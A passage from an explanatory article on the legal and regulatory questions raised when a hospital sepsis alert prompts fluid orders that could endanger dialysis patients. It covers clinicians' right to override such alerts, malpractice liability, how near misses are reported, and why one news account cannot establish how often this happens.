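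Permanent kidney failure generally counts as a disability in US law. It is debatable whether creatinine "measures" that disability, and whether a protocol discriminates if it gives everyone the same volume of fluid, including patients who cannot excrete it. A hospital that silenced sepsis alerts for dialysis patients would be in a weaker legal position, because it would be withholding a warning from them because of their condition.

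The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally at least a class IIa device, so an outside body must assess it. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as it could in sepsis.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight that takes automation bias into account. After a 2026 postponement, these duties apply from December 2, 2027, to listed uses such as emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A rule-based alert with manually set thresholds would probably fall outside the AI Act but could still be a medical device.

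### Laws on the right to override

In 2026, California came close to giving nurses a legal right to override AI. On September 30, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill and vetoed a stronger one.

The signed bill, AB 1979, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text published by GovBuddy (*AB 1979*, 2026) requires hospitals to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care. This requirement covers registered nurses within their scope of practice. Hospitals also may not let AI by itself perform a clinical task that the law reserves for licensed staff.

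AB 1979 defines decision support as an AI system, so it may not cover rule-based alerts, even though a charge nurse can insist on the protocol just as firmly after a rule-based alert as after an AI one. Medical boards can act against physicians who violate the law, but the law gives nurses no new way to complain if a hospital disciplines them for pausing an infusion.

AB 2575 would have barred retaliation against staff who overrode or relied on decision-support software, and let them complain to the state's labor commissioner. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 Rage Against the Machine*, the bill's author, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, described a "double bind" in which staff are blamed for following the machine when it is wrong but risk punishment for overriding it.

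Hospitals, physicians and health plans opposed the bill. In a letter published by the California Hospital Association, their coalition argued that the bill would let any health worker override software without review or supervision, and that this could harm patients. The objection is stronger when a worker stops antibiotics than when a worker briefly pauses a fluid bolus.

Committee members at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, worried that an early version of the bill might shield employees from all professional accountability. Legislators amended the bill to bar retaliation based "solely" on overriding a tool's output or relying on it, without changing the clinician's duty to meet the standard of care. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the "solely" test was impractical and that the labor commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge standards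 of care. Holland & Knight report that he still praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to try again.

Neither California measure would have covered Hart, who works in Nevada. U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* on October 9, 2025. It would protect clinicians who override AI, keep them anonymous and shield people who report violations. The bill went to the Senate's health committee and has not become law.

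Union contracts partly protect nurses. The clause Beebe used at UC Davis gave her union a discussion before the hospital introduced a device, but such a clause does not let a nurse stop an infusion. Many union contracts also require just cause for discipline, so a nurse can challenge a penalty before an arbitrator, usually months later. A term that barred discipline for a good-faith pause would help more, and a hospital could agree to it without legislation. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that members of the California Nurses Association picketed over AI at Kaiser Permanente in September 2026.

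### Who is liable when a protocol injures a patient

No reported court decision appears to settle who is liable when a sepsis alert leads to a harmful infusion. Ordinary malpractice law applies, and a few older cases about other treatments suggest how courts might reason. A patient generally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused an injury. If the woman in Henderson was not harmed, she would have had no grounds to sue, even if the instruction was bad.

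A clinician who follows the protocol has a useful but incomplete defense. The protocol is evidence of what careful clinicians do, and the clinician's lawyer could cite the retrospective studies in which dialysis patients who received the full volume did no worse. The patient's lawyer would ask why nobody examined the patient first. The defense is weaker when the danger was more obvious, so the protocol would offer little protection to a physician who ordered two liters for a breathless patient with a dialysis catheter.

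A clinician who refuses to give fluid could face a lawsuit if the patient deteriorates for lack of it. Careful notes, a prompt call to a physician and an alternative such as a vasopressor would help the clinician's case, but a nurse who declined and did nothing more would be hard to defend.

A nurse who withholds fluid that a sepsis protocol calls for could lose her job. In *Warthen v. Toms River Community Memorial Hospital* (1985), a New Jersey appeals court upheld the dismissal of a nurse who had refused to dialyze a terminally ill patient. The court held that the nurses' code of ethics, which she had relied on, did not protect her. But Warthen objected on moral grounds to a treatment that the patient's family wanted. A nurse who withholds fluid because it could flood the patient's lungs has a stronger argument, based on patient safety, though its success would depend on state law.

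Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence, and they can also be liable for their own. The classic case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), in which a young man lost his leg after a physician applied a cast too tightly. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, reasoning that the jury could have found it had too few trained nurses to recognize and report the loss of circulation. The court also allowed the jury to consider the hospital's bylaws and outside standards as evidence of what it should have done. By the same reasoning, a patient could argue that a hospital was negligent to adopt a sepsis protocol with no step for dialysis patients, or to leave nurses without a physician to call.

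The closest case for a developer is *Lowe v. Cerner Corp.* (2022), in which a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit on behalf of a man who suffered brain damage after surgery. His lawyers argued that the design of Cerner's order screen had kept him from getting the continuous oxygen monitoring his surgeon meant to order. The court did not decide whether the software was defective. An order form that fills in 30 mL/kg of fluid for a dialysis patient raises a similar design question, but if the hospital chose that default, the developer will blame the hospital.

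Developers may also argue that a nurse's or physician's failure to override the software was a "superseding cause", an event that breaks the causal link between the software and the injury. California's AB 2575, which was vetoed, would have barred this defense (CalMatters, *AB 2575*, 2026). State law already stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The superseding-cause defense is weak here because courts generally do not excuse a party for someone else's mistake if the party should have foreseen it. A patient's lawyer could cite the experiments on automation bias to argue that a developer or hospital should have expected a busy physician to accept the default. The same experiments would help the physician less, since she still had a duty to examine her patient.

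The midyear edition of Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) found that many states had introduced bills on liability for harm from AI tools, but none had yet passed in 2026.

### How to report a near miss

Lawsuits depend on injuries, so they provide little information about cases in which a nurse protected the patient in time. Those cases become known only if someone reports them, and reporting an event like the one in Henderson is mostly voluntary.

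| Where the report goes | Does a near miss have to go there? | Who can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own reporting system | Depends on hospital policy | Staff at that hospital |
| A patient safety organization | No | Member hospitals, through confidential analysis |
| FDA | Usually not | The public, if FDA posts the report |
| AI Incident Database | No | The public |

Hart or the charge nurse could have filed a report in the hospital's own system. A useful report would identify the alert, the order or spoken instruction that followed, and what the record showed about dialysis at the time. If staff file it only as "disagreement between nurses", people who later search for problems with the sepsis alert won't find it.

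The hospital could report the case to a patient safety organization, which collects cases from many hospitals and looks for patterns. A 2005 federal law makes this material confidential and largely keeps it out of lawsuits. Staff can therefore be frank, but other hospitals and the developer may never hear of the case.

When a device may have caused a death or serious injury, FDA requires the hospital to report it to the manufacturer within ten working days, and to the agency as well if the patient died. Hospitals do not have to report near misses, although anyone can do so voluntarily through FDA's MedWatch program. Manufacturers have to report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they recurred. But if the woman in Henderson had sepsis, the alert did not malfunction. The fault lay in a protocol that FDA does not regulate, so a manufacturer could follow every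 reporting rule without reporting such a case.

The AI Incident Database is open to everyone and normally relies on published accounts. It also accepts unpublished "variants", incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system as one already listed. The Henderson entry lists the developer as unknown, so a nurse elsewhere who saw a similar incident could not tell whether her hospital used the same system.

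### Why one press account cannot yield a rate

Calculating how often sepsis alerts endanger dialysis patients requires the number of dangerous orders and the number of dialysis patients who could have received one. Schellmann's article describes one case but doesn't give a total.

Suppose that 20,000 dialysis patients a year trigger a sepsis alert while their blood pressure is low. If a nurse has to stop an unexamined fluid bolus for one in 100 of them, there are 200 near misses a year, compared with two if the rate is one in 10,000. A reporter could find a striking example at either rate, so an article about it would not show how common these near misses are.

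Counting incident reports from many hospitals would not establish how often sepsis alerts lead to harm, because the count also depends on how readily nurses speak up. The most harmful cases can also go unreported. If nobody notices a patient's dialysis fistula, staff may attribute breathing trouble from excess fluid to pneumonia. The FDA warns that its device reports alone cannot establish how often an event occurs.

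A hospital could estimate the rate of dangerous orders by reviewing every dialysis patient who triggered an alert over a set period, whether or not anyone complained. If it reviewed 300 patients and found one dangerous order, the estimate would be 0.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 1.8 percent. If it found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent.
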